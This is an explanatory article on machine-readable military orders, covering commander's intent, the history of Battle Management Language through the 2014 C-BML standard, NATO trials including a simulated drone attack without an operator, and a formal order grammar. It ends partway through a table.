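# Machine-readable military orders for soldiers, simulations and robots, and human oversight of the machines that act on them

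## Military orders, commander's intent and why software could not read them

A machine-readable military order is written in a formal language, with a fixed vocabulary and fixed rules for combining its words, so that both people and software can act on it. Armies and standards bodies have worked on such languages since the 1990s. The best known is Battle Management Language (BML), which began as a US Army prototype. A multinational version, Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML), became a standard in 2014 and has since been succeeded by C2SIM. The early aim was to make training cheaper by letting staffs send orders from their ordinary planning software to simulated troops without anyone retyping them. Researchers later used the same languages to send orders to robots, which raises questions that training exercises do not, such as what the law requires of an order to a machine and who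 is responsible for what the machine does.

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over assigned forces, and a C2 system is the software staffs use to plan, send orders and track units. A simulated unit is a company, tank or aircraft that exists only in a computer model, where a program determines how it moves and fights. A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them under the control of a program. An operator may steer a robot's every movement by remote control, or give it a destination and let it find its way while a person watches and can intervene. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action.

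### The operations order

Western armies write the instructions for an operation in a standard five-part document called an operations order. Here is a short invented example from the commander of a company of about a hundred soldiers.

1. *Situation.* About thirty enemy soldiers hold the woods north of the bridge at Alder. Our 2nd Battalion will cross the river there tomorrow. Families still live in Alder village, at the southern end of the bridge.
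2. *Mission.* B Company seizes the bridge at Alder by 0600 tomorrow so that 2nd Battalion can cross the river.
3. *Execution.* I want the battalion and its vehicles on the north bank by noon, with no enemy left who can fire on the crossing. 1st Platoon takes the bridge, 2nd Platoon clears the woods, 3rd Platoon waits in reserve. No artillery within 500 metres of the village. Nobody goes north of the railway line without my permission.
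4. *Administration and logistics.* Every platoon carries water and ammunition for 24 hours. Wounded go to the farm at the crossroads.
5. *Command and signal.* I will be with 1st Platoon. The leader of 2nd Platoon takes over if I cannot command. Report the bridge taken with the code word "Maple".

The headings vary a little. The Civil Air Patrol, the US Air Force's civilian auxiliary, calls the fourth "service support". It also teaches two shorter relatives of the full order: a warning order, sent early so that units can start preparing, and a fragmentary order, which carries updates. In a US Army lesson script on the Federation of American Scientists website, the mission paragraph covers who, what, when, where and why, with the "what" as the task and the "why" as the purpose. The third part is the longest in practice. Southern University's *Tac OPORD Outline*, a handout for officer cadets,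 labels it "the How" and splits it into the commander's intent, the concept of operation, the tasks of each unit, and coordinating instructions such as routes and formations.

An order like this can convey a task, a purpose and a limit, and it matters which of them a formal language can express. Suppose the enemy blows up the bridge at 0500 and the leader of 1st Platoon cannot reach the company commander by radio. The task, to seize the bridge, is now impossible. The purpose, to get the battalion across by noon, still holds, so a sensible platoon leader starts looking for a ford. The limit on artillery near the village also still applies. A machine given only the task would halt or keep driving towards the destroyed bridge.

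### Intent, mission command and rules of engagement

The sentence that begins "I want" in the example is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state that counts as success. It is meant to guide subordinates when the plan fails. *Commander's Intent* (Straight, 1996) reproduces the US Army's 1993 definition, which called for a concise statement of purpose and desired end state that commanders two levels down had to understand. In *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 staff college monograph, Ryan separates the intent (the broad aim) from the commander's intentions (the plan for reaching it), and complains that the Army had confused the two words since 1905, when one of its manuals first mentioned intentions. Commander's intent returned to prominence in American doctrine in 1982, and officers have argued ever since about what the statement should contain.

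Intent is central to mission command (*Auftragstaktik* in German), in which a commander states the aim and limits and leaves the method to the subordinate. Straight traces mission command to Helmuth von Moltke, the field marshal whose campaigns had united Germany by 1871. Moltke thought that nobody could foresee the course of an operation past the first contact with the enemy, so his orders gave the task and its purpose but not the method. General Grant had done something similar in a letter to General Sherman in April 1864, quoted in *Tactics 101* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2008). He described "the work it is desirable to have done" and left Sherman free to do it in his own way, but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Widder (2002) gives an example from the lowest ranks, the German capture of the Belgian fortress of Eben Emael in May 1940, which tested the initiative of a first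 lieutenant and a noncommissioned officer.

Ryan writes that such freedom requires subordinates who are willing and able to act alone, have the authority to do so, and have information that points them in a useful direction. Colonel Bernd Horn, in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), adds that mission command does not suit everyone. Inexperienced people and some coalition partners may lack the training for it, and a sudden crisis may call for direct orders. However, an article in the Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that clear intent becomes more important as communications become more likely to fail.

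Armies also differ in how much freedom their orders leave subordinates. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009), a review by a Canadian defence scientist, discusses a distinction that the researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes draw between "problem solving" and "problem bounding". In problem solving, which they attribute to the US Army, the commander gives substantial guidance on how to reach the objective. In problem bounding, which they attribute to the British, orders are often a third as detailed and set limits within which the subordinate looks for a solution.

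Real intent statements loosely fit that picture. In the early 1990s the psychologist Gary Klein sorted the contents of 35 American statements from field exercises into seven kinds of information. Only eight of the 35 mentioned the goals of the higher command, and more than a third of the text described the plan, which the rest of the order already contained. British and Australian officers surveyed by other researchers gave the higher purpose much more weight. The comparison is shaky, as Stewart admits, because Klein counted what officers wrote while the other researchers asked for opinions. Klein also suspected that the American officers left out higher goals because the exercise had no higher headquarters in it.

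Judging by those studies, officers do not think of the intent statement as the place for prohibitions, and this bears directly on machines. Klein had a category for "anti-goals", outcomes the commander does not want. Of all the categories, it appeared least in the American statements, and the Australians rated it least important. The British officers, who made up their own categories, had none like it.

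Many of the prohibitions are in the rules of engagement, the directives on when, where and how force may be used. A higher authority normally issues them for a whole operation or theatre, and a unit's order repeats them, adds to them or refers to them. Typical rules permit soldiers to fire at a person who attacks them or is plainly about to, or reserve the decision to shell a built-up area for a senior commander. These rules still apply when a plan fails, so they are limits in the sense of the bridge example. Applying them takes judgement, since someone has to decide, for example, whether a man on a roof is about to attack. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, note that US Army leaders often met situations in which rules of engagement, standard procedures and drills were not enough by themselves, and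 had to rely on their understanding of their commander's intent.

Much of that understanding is never written down. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann compare intent to an iceberg. The tip is the explicit part, which appears in the order. The part below the waterline is implicit, and consists of all the personal, military and cultural expectations that the commander assumes but does not state. For example, nobody wrote in the invented order that 1st Platoon should not use the villagers as cover.

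### How well intent passes between people

An experiment with four US battalions suggests that officers often fail to understand one another's intent, so a formal language may need to do more than copy what they already do. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (Shattuck, 2000), published in the US Army journal Military Review, reports the experiment, and *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) gives more of the method.

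The four battalion commanders each received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to their battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, while the company commanders thought they were practising order-writing.

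An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something stopped the companies from completing their task, although they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had finished with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next. The battalion's intent statement contained enough information to choose a response in both situations. Each battalion commander first told the researchers what he expected his subordinates to do. The company commanders then thought aloud on camera about what they would do, and the battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether their answers matched what he had expected.

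Sixteen company commanders with two reports each gave a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged 17 of them a match, or 53 per cent. The researchers then excluded six of those matches. In three, the company commander had reached the right answer by luck, staying where he was because he had misread the information. In the other three, the company commander's answer differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander had accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

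The tapes also offered clues to why officers matched or missed. Officers who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the battalion's intent statement and its procedures, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Officers who missed generally did not refer to the intent statement. One ordered a move he had no time to complete, and the enemy would have caught his company in the flank. A few refused to act until they had more information, and others did not use the information they had. Some held rigidly to their assigned mission while an event in a neighbouring area threatened the battalion's whole purpose.

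Battalion and company commanders sometimes disagreed about what doctrinal terms meant. Shattuck gives the example of "delay", which in doctrine means trading ground for time. A company commander who thought it meant holding the ground would confidently make the wrong decision. Some company commanders had worked for their battalion commander for a week and others for 21 months, but the data showed no link between time working together and success.

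The 34 per cent figure is limited evidence. It comes from sixteen officers of one army, working in garrison on one type of scenario. The episodes are not independent, because each officer supplied two of them and four officers shared each judge. Even if they were independent, 11 out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 52 per cent.

Stewart's more interesting objection is that the battalion commanders answered the wrong question. They judged whether a subordinate's decision matched their own proposed course of action, rather than whether it fell within their intent, as several different decisions might. On this view the three "right lines" cases are successes, and the figure rises to 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. Some of the 15 rejected answers may also have been acceptable, but nobody checked. Stewart is probably right, and 34 per cent is best read as the rate at which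 subordinates picked their superior's own solution for the right reasons. The objection weakens the figure more than it weakens the list of causes, because an officer who ignores the intent statement or defines "delay" differently has a problem under any scoring.

Shattuck and Woods thought part of the trouble was how commanders wrote. A statement of intent can describe a path (a sequence of steps to follow) or a state to reach. American doctrine asked for a state, but in the experiment the sections on method were often so specific that they amounted to a path, which is of no use to a subordinate once an unforeseen event blocks it. The problem also occurs outside armies. In an earlier field study by Woods and colleagues of technicians working with a diagnostic computer program, the correct route to a solution departed from the prepared procedure in 78 per cent of cases.

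Later researchers mostly changed the measure instead of repeating the experiment. Stewart's chapter in Stouffer and Farley's book reviews eight studies, including one of a multinational headquarters exercise in which over 100 participants marked statements as true or false given the commander's intent. They were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best because they had a better idea of what the commander did not want, and so were better at rejecting false statements.

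In *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) used a similar test in a US-Singaporean experiment. They expected teams with video conferencing and shared maps to do better than teams with only chat and email, but the chat and email teams did better. The software may not explain this result, because 67 per cent of the first group had previously served in peacekeeping or similar operations, against 18 per cent of those who answered in the second. The researchers also treated knowing the commander's intent and knowing the situation as the same thing, but they are different in the case of the blown bridge.

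Two further studies suggest that people can understand a leader's intent better when more of it is made explicit. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, had participants in a simulated police task rank possible courses of action, and found that leaders and subordinates agreed more when the leader's values were explicit. Orvis and colleagues had 166 soldiers in 49 teams talk through "what if" scenarios with their leader for about an hour, and agreement with the leader rose afterwards. That study had no comparison group, and because the soldiers filled in the second questionnaire straight after the session, it shows little about how long the effect lasts.

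### Why software could not read an order

The C2 systems of the 1990s could transmit operations orders but could not interpret them. They sent messages in set formats with named fields, and where a field held a number, a unit's name or a map reference, another program could use it directly. However, the main part of an operations order went into free-text fields. A program treats "B Company seizes the bridge at Alder by 0600" in such a field as a string of characters. It can store the string, send it on, display it and find the word "bridge" in it, but it cannot work out that a certain unit in its database has to be at a certain place by a certain time.

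While helping to build a large simulation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, Kleiner, Carey and Beach worked on a translator between the US military's standard message formats and the language of the simulation (*Communication Mission-Type Orders to Virtual Commanders*, 1998). They found that situation reports and requests for artillery fire consisted of defined data and could be translated field by field. The operations order was harder to translate because its third paragraph, which held the intent, priorities and phases of the operation, relied on natural language, the habits of a particular unit and knowledge of the wider situation, and nobody had an effective way to turn these into data.

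So people translated the orders for the simulation. In a large computer-assisted exercise, the staff in training sent its orders to "player/controllers", who sat in work cells fitted out like field command posts. The controllers read each order, typed the corresponding commands into the simulation, watched what happened, and wrote it up as military reports for the staff. According to Kleiner and colleagues, a large exercise needed at least as many support personnel as the training audience had members. Another drawback was that an experienced controller can fix a vague order while typing it in, so the staff that wrote it never finds out that it was vague.

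The DARPA project tried to replace some of these people with "virtual commanders", programs that played the leaders of tank and attack helicopter companies and gave orders to the simulated vehicles under them. Its 1997 demonstration passed several of the data-like messages between real C2 systems and the simulation. But someone still wrote the orders in the full five-paragraph format, and someone who knew both soldiering and the simulation translated them and entered them at a workstation.

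The team decided against having commanders write the third paragraph as a list of standard tasks from the Army's training manuals. The software could have translated such a list easily, but commanders would have been telling subordinates how to do the job step by step. Under Army doctrine, they were supposed to issue mission-type orders instead.

The length and loose wording of orders made them harder for software to read. A division or corps order typically ran to 400 or 500 pages, and Kleiner and colleagues describe one of 452 pages, much of it repetition or standing procedure. Writers also used doctrinal terms loosely, and might write "defeat" in the intent paragraph and "destroy" in the concept of operations for the same enemy. Destroying a force means wrecking it physically, while a force is defeated when it has lost the will or the means to fight, even if most of it is intact. Shattuck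 found the same problem with "delay", but a human subordinate can ask what the commander meant, and software could not.

Kleiner and colleagues proposed keeping the five paragraphs but restricting the language used in them. Commanders would use only doctrinal terms, in their defined meanings, and state each task as who, what, when, where and why. To show that this was possible, they took the intent paragraph of a real corps order from an exercise set in Korea, cut it from 417 words to 214, and then put it into a table of fewer than 100 words. They argued that a commander's personality and emphasis belonged in the face-to-face briefing and could be left out of the written order without loss.

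Their own example does not fully support this. In the original, the corps attacks to complete the encirclement of enemy forces and to let a South Korean corps pass north and restore the pre-war demarcation line. In the table, the "why" of the corps' attack is "link-up" with a neighbouring army. This is only the next task, and the table omits restoring the demarcation line, which was the reason for the whole operation. The 214-word version also names one South Korean army as the partner for the link-up in its first sentence and a different one in its end state. A company commander would query the mismatch, but a program would detect it only if someone had written it to do so. As for the face-to-face briefing, many of Shattuck's company commanders still missed the intent after briefing their plans back to their superiors.

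Kleiner and colleagues suggested formatting orders in a markup language such as XML, which was then new. Tags around the parts of an order would let a program pick out the essentials while leaving the commander some freedom of style.

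## From the first US Army prototype to the 2014 coalition standard

The virtual commanders in the DARPA project of the 1990s already gave and received orders in a formal language, the Command and Control Simulation Interface Language (CCSIL, pronounced "cecil"). DARPA sponsored it in 1995 as part of a programme called Synthetic Theater of War. *Command and Control Simulation Interface Language (CCSIL)* (Salisbury, 1995) described its use for messages among "command entities" (the programs that played leaders) and the small computer-generated units under them. The simulation separately broadcast every vehicle's true position. According to *Command Forces*, an outline of the same work, CCSIL messages travelled in the data packets that stood for radio signals, so what a simulated commander had heard could differ from what was true in the simulation.

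Pullen, a computer scientist at George Mason University in Virginia who worked on many of CCSIL's successors, thought it was reasonably capable. The slides of a NATO lecture series, *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) and C2SIM*, call it a good first step that "proved complex to use". CCSIL dealt with the information that programs needed to exchange, which may have been part of the trouble, since it gave staff officers little reason to learn the language. BML's designers started from the words officers already used.

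### What BML was meant to be

Kleiner and Carey were among those designers. In 1999 the US Army's Modeling and Simulation Office published a standard that sorted doctrinal terms under the "five Ws" the two had proposed earlier: who, what, when, where and why. In 2001 Carey, Kleiner, Michael Hieb and Richard Brown made the case for BML in a paper for the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), a body of developers and users that writes standards for connecting simulations.

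In *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability*, Tolk, Hieb and colleagues (2005) define BML as an unambiguous language for commanding forces and equipment in military operations and for giving everyone a shared picture of the situation. They point out that this definition does not limit BML to humans. It was intended for real troops, simulated troops and "robotic forces", although the robots were still only planned.

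Tolk and colleagues credit the 2001 paper with four principles. BML had to be unambiguous, allow the full expression of the commander's intent, use the data formats of existing C2 systems where possible, and let every unit report on itself, its mission and its surroundings.

The first two principles are hard to satisfy together, because much of a commander's intent is implicit, and what a commander does write often depends on the reader's judgement. Tolk and colleagues address this in a footnote. They call BML a "digitized commander's intent", but by this they mean everything an executing system needs to understand what the commander wants, including ordinary tasks. They did not expect BML to replace the intent paragraph of an operations order, which would stay as free text. The design was therefore narrower than the phrase suggests. In the bridge example, the machine would still receive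 the sentence about getting the battalion across by noon as a string of characters.

Hieb, Tolk and colleagues (2004), in *Extensible Battle Management Language (XBML)*, added that BML must make no distinction between live and simulated forces. A staff would write the same order for a human subordinate, a simulation or a "semi-autonomous robotic entity". This suited training, since staffs could practise with the tools they would use in war. It also meant that a reader might not be able to tell from an order whether a person or a program would carry it out. Software had to account for the difference later, when it converted the order into a form the recipient could use. A platoon leader told to "seize the bridge" works out the steps, but a robot that cannot plan needs a person or another program to specify them.

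### The 2003 proof of principle

The Army's team showed its first prototype in late 2002 and early 2003. The demonstration started with a real brigade order from the National Training Center, the Army's exercise ground in California. It showed how a staff could use that order to build a battalion order and have a simulation carry out the battalion order. An order passed through five stages.

1. *Planning tool.* A staff officer wrote the brigade order in a prototype Army planning system called CAPES, which exported it as an XML document with its own set of tags.
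2. *Parser.* A small program read the tags, worked out which database entry each piece of the order belonged to, and put it there.
3. *Database.* The team had taken the Army's standard data model and added more than 100 tables and relations to it, so that it could hold tasks in doctrinal terms.
4. *Editing screen.* An officer used the brigade order as the basis for more detailed orders to subordinate units, filling in the five Ws within the rules of the language.
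5. *Translator and simulation.* Another program took the finished order from the database, replaced the doctrinal terms with ones that the simulation could interpret, and wrote an order file. The simulation, OneSAF Testbed, then moved its units accordingly.

The prototype removed the retyping but still relied on an officer to think through what each subordinate unit should do. Previously, a player/controller had interpreted the order for the computer, deciding which commands would make a simulated company "seize" something. In the prototype, the programmers who wrote the translator had made those decisions in advance for every order. This was more consistent, but a programmer's misreading of a doctrinal term would affect every order that used it, with nobody at a keyboard to notice the error.

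Hieb and colleagues describe modest aims for the prototype. It was meant to prove that Army doctrine could supply an unambiguous vocabulary, that a C2 database could serve as the hub, and that one application could work with both a planning tool and a simulation. A single demonstration can establish the last two, but it is weaker evidence for the first, because two officers might still mean different things by the same menu entry, as Shattuck's commanders did with "delay".

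### The five Ws in a NATO data model

The prototype's database held US Army terms in a US Army structure, which was of limited use to a coalition. Its developers therefore turned to a NATO data model, the Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model (C2IEDM), which came from work that began with a NATO study in 1980. A data model is a fixed list of the kinds of things, attributes and permitted values that systems may exchange. The C2IEDM had 176 categories of information with more than 1,500 elements. Each country could keep its own C2 system as long as that system translated to and from the common model.

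Hieb and colleagues showed where the five Ws would go in it. Here is their scheme applied to B Company's mission in the invented order.

| Question | Place in the data model | B Company's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who | An organisation, with its type and size | B Company |
| What | An action, marked as a task or an event | Seize |
| Where | A location, which can belong to a unit, facility, feature, person or item of materiel | The bridge at Alder |
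| When | Planned start and end of the task, and its shortest, longest and estimated duration | Finished by 0600 tomorrow |
| Why | An objective attached to the action, with a category code | 2nd Battalion's crossing |

The first four rows are straightforward, and with them a program can check whether B Company is at the bridge at 0600. The "why" is harder. In the diagram that Hieb and colleagues give, the objective has an index number and a category code, which a program can use to sort objectives but which provide little guidance on what to do if the bridge is gone. The record that links a unit to an action also has a separate "intent-text" field, but anything a commander typed there would again be prose.

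The five questions also leave out limits. The ban on artillery within 500 metres of the village does not fit any of the five rows, because it is not something B Company does at a certain time and place. A US-German project called SINCE added "which" (the equipment or supplies involved) and "how" (such matters as formation and command relationships), but neither was meant for prohibitions.

Hieb and colleagues expected users to need different vocabularies, or "dialects", because an air force employs its forces differently from an army. To keep the dialects compatible, they adopted NATO's rules for extending the model. A developer with something new to express should first add a permitted value to an existing attribute, then a new subtype if that was not enough, and a new concept only as a last resort. The countries in an exercise would still have to agree beforehand on which extensions to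 use.

### From one army to a coalition

All the parts of the 2003 prototype had to run on one local network, and each communicated with the database in its own way. In the next version, Extensible BML (XBML), the team put the parts on different computers and had them exchange XML messages over the web. After that phase ended in spring 2004, the team began moving the database to the NATO model, and in December 2004 the team demonstrated air operations alongside ground operations. A further version, Joint BML, added maritime operations and urban warfare in 2007.

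British researchers used the US Army's prototype to examine whether BML would suit UK doctrine. Tolk and colleagues report no conclusion, and in 2005 the UK was still planning work to find out whether the American approach met its needs. Meanwhile, the French had independently built a similar system, APLET, which took a brigade staff's possible plans from the French army's C2 system and simulated them so that the staff could compare the results. They tried it in a brigade exercise in November 2004. Two teams had separately arrived at much the same idea, which is better evidence of a real need than the number of countries that expressed interest at conferences.

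In the joint US-French prototype that followed, CAPES and APLET supplied plans to a shared database on the extended NATO model, and an American simulation called JSAF acted on them. The prototype was part of the work of a French-led NATO exploratory team, which seven countries had set up at a meeting in Paris in February 2005. SISO had started a study group on a coalition language a few months earlier. From then on, NATO's researchers built and tried out systems while SISO's volunteers wrote the standard.

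### MSG-048 and the week at Manassas

NATO chartered a full technical group, MSG-048, in 2006. Its first large demonstration, in 2007, passed only orders from C2 systems to simulations. The second, in 2008, also passed reports back. Both demonstrations tested whether the connections worked, and in 2009 the group brought in officers to judge whether the connections were useful.

*An Expanded C2-Simulation Experimental Environment Based on BML* (Pullen, Heffner and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting experiment, which ran from 2 to 6 November 2009 at George Mason University's campus in Manassas, Virginia. Canada, France, the UK and the US brought both C2 systems and simulations. The Netherlands and Norway brought only C2 systems, Spain brought only simulations, and Germany supplied an editor for writing orders. Two officers played the commanders of a French and a Norwegian battalion in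 an invented operation near the Caspian Sea. A brigade commander controlled the supporting aircraft, drones and American reconnaissance squadron, and the scenario's writers played the enemy.

Most of the national C2 systems could not write BML, so each of these had a gateway, a program that translated between the system's database and BML. The Dutch gateway, for example, passed its orders to the German editor, where a user could choose units and places from menus and a map. Orders then went to a central server, which forwarded them to every simulation that had subscribed to orders. Each simulation selected the tasks for the units it was simulating. Reports returned through the same server to the C2 systems that had requested them.

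The battalion commanders used the simulation for planning, training and mission rehearsal. When planning, they ran their plans faster than real time and could see both what was happening in the simulation and what their troops believed was happening. In training, they led a few hours of the operation in real time and saw only what a headquarters would normally see. The mission rehearsal was similar to the training but included the reconnaissance units.

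Pullen and colleagues write that the officers "very much supported the BML concept" and considered training its most imminent use. *Lessons Learned from MSG-048*, a set of briefing slides by members of the group, goes further and states that all the officers believed in the concept. The officers also wanted better ways to coordinate orders across nations, and they noted that existing C2 systems were not designed for quick changes of plan. Using another country's simulation was awkward too, because its units fought according to that country's tactics. Even when the common language conveyed an order intact, the unit receiving it might act in a way its commander did not expect.

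This is weak evidence for BML's military value. The organisers collected opinions through interviews and a questionnaire, with too few participants for statistical analysis. The officers had no battalion staffs because not enough people were available. No comparison group sent orders the old way through human controllers, so nobody could tell how much time the new method saved or how many errors it prevented. Technical problems continued into the week, although the systems worked together and the group met many of its goals. The organisers had also planned for the enemy side to cause surprises by sending new orders mid-battle, but ran out of time. That would have been the most interesting test, because commander's intent is meant for changing circumstances.

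The technical results were better. After about eight months of preparation, eleven systems from different countries, most of them not designed to work together, exchanged orders and reports. The version of BML they used met the basic needs of the scenario, but the simulations could report on each object only once a minute to avoid overloading the system.

### The simulated armed drone

Canada brought a simulated unit of Predator-B drones to the Manassas trial. Pullen and colleagues note that this was the first time MSG-048 had commanded a simulated robotic force directly through BML. During the week, the officer in charge of the drones sent a new order to attack an enemy position, and the simulation carried it out "with no human intervention".

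In the Canadian set-up, software replaced the crew who, in ordinary drone operations at the time, received the order and flew the aircraft from a ground control station. A program called a command agent read the BML order, applied its own decision rules to the task, and passed the result to a simulated ground station that imitated an operator's inputs. The ground station sent the drone messages in the format of STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling unmanned aircraft, so the simulated drone took its instructions through the same interface as a real one.

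An officer had picked the position to attack, so this was not an autonomous weapon system in the sense of one that selects its own targets. But the trial removed the operator between the commander and the aircraft. In a real attack, that operator might see a family walk into the target area and hold fire, or might question an order whose coordinates seemed wrong.

Nobody at Manassas tested what would replace those checks. Pullen and colleagues do not report any attempt to cancel an attack after the order had gone out, or to see how the agent handled an order that broke the rules of engagement. The French C2 system had a function for managing such rules, and the Spanish simulation had its own predefined set. But the paper describes no exchange of rules between the two, so a simulated unit could presumably follow its built-in rules even if they differed from those the commander's staff had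 recorded in the French system.

The one-minute reporting interval was a sensible way to protect a server during an exercise, but it would be a long gap for someone supervising an armed aircraft. At 300 kilometres an hour, an aircraft covers five kilometres in a minute.

The developers reasonably left these things out, because they were testing whether systems could share orders and reports well enough to be useful to staffs, and a simulated missile harms nobody. But the Manassas result cannot support a claim that BML makes armed machines easier to control. If anything, it showed that an attack order in data form could be routed around the operator with little extra work.

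### MSG-085, scenario files and the standard

MSG-048's successor, MSG-085, started in 2010 to bring the language closer to operational use. Pullen (2013), in *Next Steps in MSDL and C-BML Alignment for Convergence*, counts twelve nations in MSG-085, compared with nine at Manassas.

One of its tasks was to improve how systems are set up before an exercise, a stage that the organisers at Manassas had found needed more work in 2009. Every system needs the names and positions of the units before the exercise starts, or an order to "1st Platoon" has no definite recipient. SISO already had a standard file format for this, the Military Scenario Definition Language (MSDL), which describes the opposing sides, their units, and the lines and areas drawn on the map. MSG-085 combined MSDL with C-BML. The MSDL file gave each unit and map symbol a unique identifier, which all later C-BML orders and reports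 used. Pullen reported that the approach worked well in early trials.

The group held its final demonstration at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, on 12 December 2013. According to the GMU C4I Center's *NATO MSG-085 Final Demonstration*, the event linked six C2 systems from outside the US with five national simulations, through servers from two countries. The dialects that Hieb and colleagues had foreseen were by now a practical problem, because the systems used three incompatible schemas, the files that define which elements an XML message may contain and in what order. A server translated between them, which kept everyone connected but added another program whose author had to decide which expressions in one dialect meant the same as those in another. As at Manassas, simulated forces carried out the orders, so the event tested cooperation among staffs and their software, not control of real machines.

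SISO approved C-BML in 2014, ten years after its study group began work. Some of the delay came from SISO's procedure, which requires a study group to show that a standard is feasible and useful before a second group can write it. The underlying NATO data model also changed during this time, from C2IEDM to its larger successor, JC3IEDM. The NATO researchers could not wait for the standard because they needed a working schema for each demonstration. For 2009 they refined their own schema from the year before, and countries built their gateways around it.

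The biggest difficulty was the size of the full C-BML schema, which drew on the NATO data model, and that model was designed to cover nearly everything armies might want to tell one another. A developer who only wanted to order a simulated company to move to a hill had to deal with far more structure than the task required. SISO therefore included a smaller "light" schema that kept what basic orders and reports needed and dropped much of the rest. The light schema was more practical, but because the standard offered both, two systems could each follow it and still need a translator between them.

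With the 2014 standard, SISO completed only the first of three planned phases. *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) Phase 1 Specification Development* (Blais, Diallo and colleagues, 2008) set out a data model, then a grammar, and then an ontology, a formal description of concepts that lets software check statements for consistency. A schema by itself can require an order to contain a task and a place, but it does not specify that "advance" needs a destination and "defend" needs something to defend. Such rules belong to the grammar, which Hieb and the German linguist Ulrich Schade had been developing since the mid-2000s and which already guided the German editor at Manassas.

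## A formal grammar for orders, with a worked example

In 2006, Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb published their grammar for orders, the Command and Control Lexical Grammar (C2LG), in which each task verb determines what else an order has to state. NATO's data model already held most of the vocabulary, but they argued in *Development of formal grammars to support coalition command and control* (2006) that a coalition needed more than a shared way of storing data. Keeping the data consistent took many ad hoc rules, and most of the software then in use did not account for differences between national doctrines. Schade and Hieb wanted systems to exchange orders, requests and reports as whole messages, in a language regular enough for programs to process automatically.

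### Why five questions are not enough

The five Ws give every order the same structure, whatever the task. Suppose B Company's commander orders 2nd Platoon (who) to support (what) at the bridge (where) at 0500 (when) so that the battalion can cross (why). All five questions have answers, but 2nd Platoon does not know which unit to support. A platoon leader would ask or make a reasonable guess, but a program would accept the order as complete and then have too little information to act on it.

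Adding a sixth question, "whom", would help with "support" but cause trouble with verbs like "rest", which describes something a unit does itself. If the form had a space for an affected unit for every verb, someone could order 1st Platoon to rest 2nd Platoon, and the software would have no rule for rejecting the order.

The single "who" is also ambiguous, because an order involves two parties. C2LG separates the tasker, who gives the task, from the taskee, who has to carry it out. For example, if the brigade lends B Company to another battalion for a day, an order that names only B Company does not show which battalion sent it, so the company cannot tell whether to follow it.

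### What a formal grammar is

A formal grammar has four parts. The terminals are the words that can appear in a finished sentence. The non-terminals are labels for groups of words, such as "Where" for a phrase that gives a place. One non-terminal is the start symbol, where every derivation begins. The rules are the permitted replacements for each non-terminal. A sentence belongs to the language if it can be produced from the start symbol by applying the rules.

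De Reus, de Krom and colleagues (2008), in *BML-enabling national C2 systems for coupling to Simulation*, use the order "advance to area Alpha as soon as possible". Four rules are enough to produce it:

```
Order → Task Where When
Task  → advance
Where → to area Alpha
When  → as soon as possible
```

"Order" is the start symbol. The first rule replaces it with "Task Where When", the second changes that to "advance Where When", and the last two fill in the place and the time. A parser is a program that works out which rules could have produced a sentence. If no combination of rules fits, the sentence is not in the language and the parser rejects it.

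The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into four types by how tightly they restrict their rules, from type 0 (unrestricted) to type 3. De Reus and colleagues, who included Schade, considered only types 2 and 3 because software can easily apply their rules. In a type 2, or context-free, grammar, a rule can replace a non-terminal with any string of words and non-terminals, regardless of what is on either side of it. The four rules above are context-free. In a type 3, or regular, grammar, a rule can replace a non-terminal only with one word, or with one word followed by one non-terminal.

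A regular grammar therefore has to build the order word by word. Its first rule turns "Order" into "advance" plus a non-terminal, N1. The next turns N1 into "to" plus N2, then N2 becomes "area" plus N3, and so on. These labels have no meaning, and none covers "to area Alpha" as a whole. But a simulation has to connect "advance" to its routine for moving a unit and "to area Alpha" to the destination of the move. With a context-free grammar, the parser returns the whole phrase labelled as the "Where".

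Tolk and two colleagues had asserted in 2007 that a regular grammar would be adequate, and de Reus and colleagues concluded that it would not. They showed that a context-free grammar is more convenient, but not that an order language needs one. An order language would need one only if a phrase could contain another phrase of its own kind with words on both sides, as brackets can nest inside brackets to any depth. The tasking rules in the 2008 paper have no such nesting, so a regular grammar could generate the same orders. A programmer could have the software attach the labels separately, but someone would then have to update them whenever the grammar changed. The context-free version is easier to maintain, and an officer with no training in linguistics can read "Order → Task Where When" and judge whether it is right.

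### The rule for a task

C2LG's rule for giving one task to one unit has this general form:

```
OB → Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected|Action) Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*
```

"OB" stands for a basic order expression. Round brackets mark parts that some orders omit, the vertical bar marks a choice, and the asterisk means "any number, including none". The table below applies the rule to the first task in Schade and Hieb's main example, an order from a multinational division to the 13th Dutch Mechanized Brigade.

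| Part | Meaning | The brigade's first task |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | The task | advance |
| Tasker | The party that gives the task | MND-West (Multinational Division West) |
| Taskee | The party that has to carry it out | M_BDE13(NL) |
| Affected or Action | The person, unit or thing the task acts on, or another task | None, because "advance" does not take one |
| Where | A route or a location, depending on the verb | along DUCK |
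| Start-When | When the task begins | start at Phase1A |
| End-When | When the task has to be finished | Left out |
| Why | The reason for the task | Left out |
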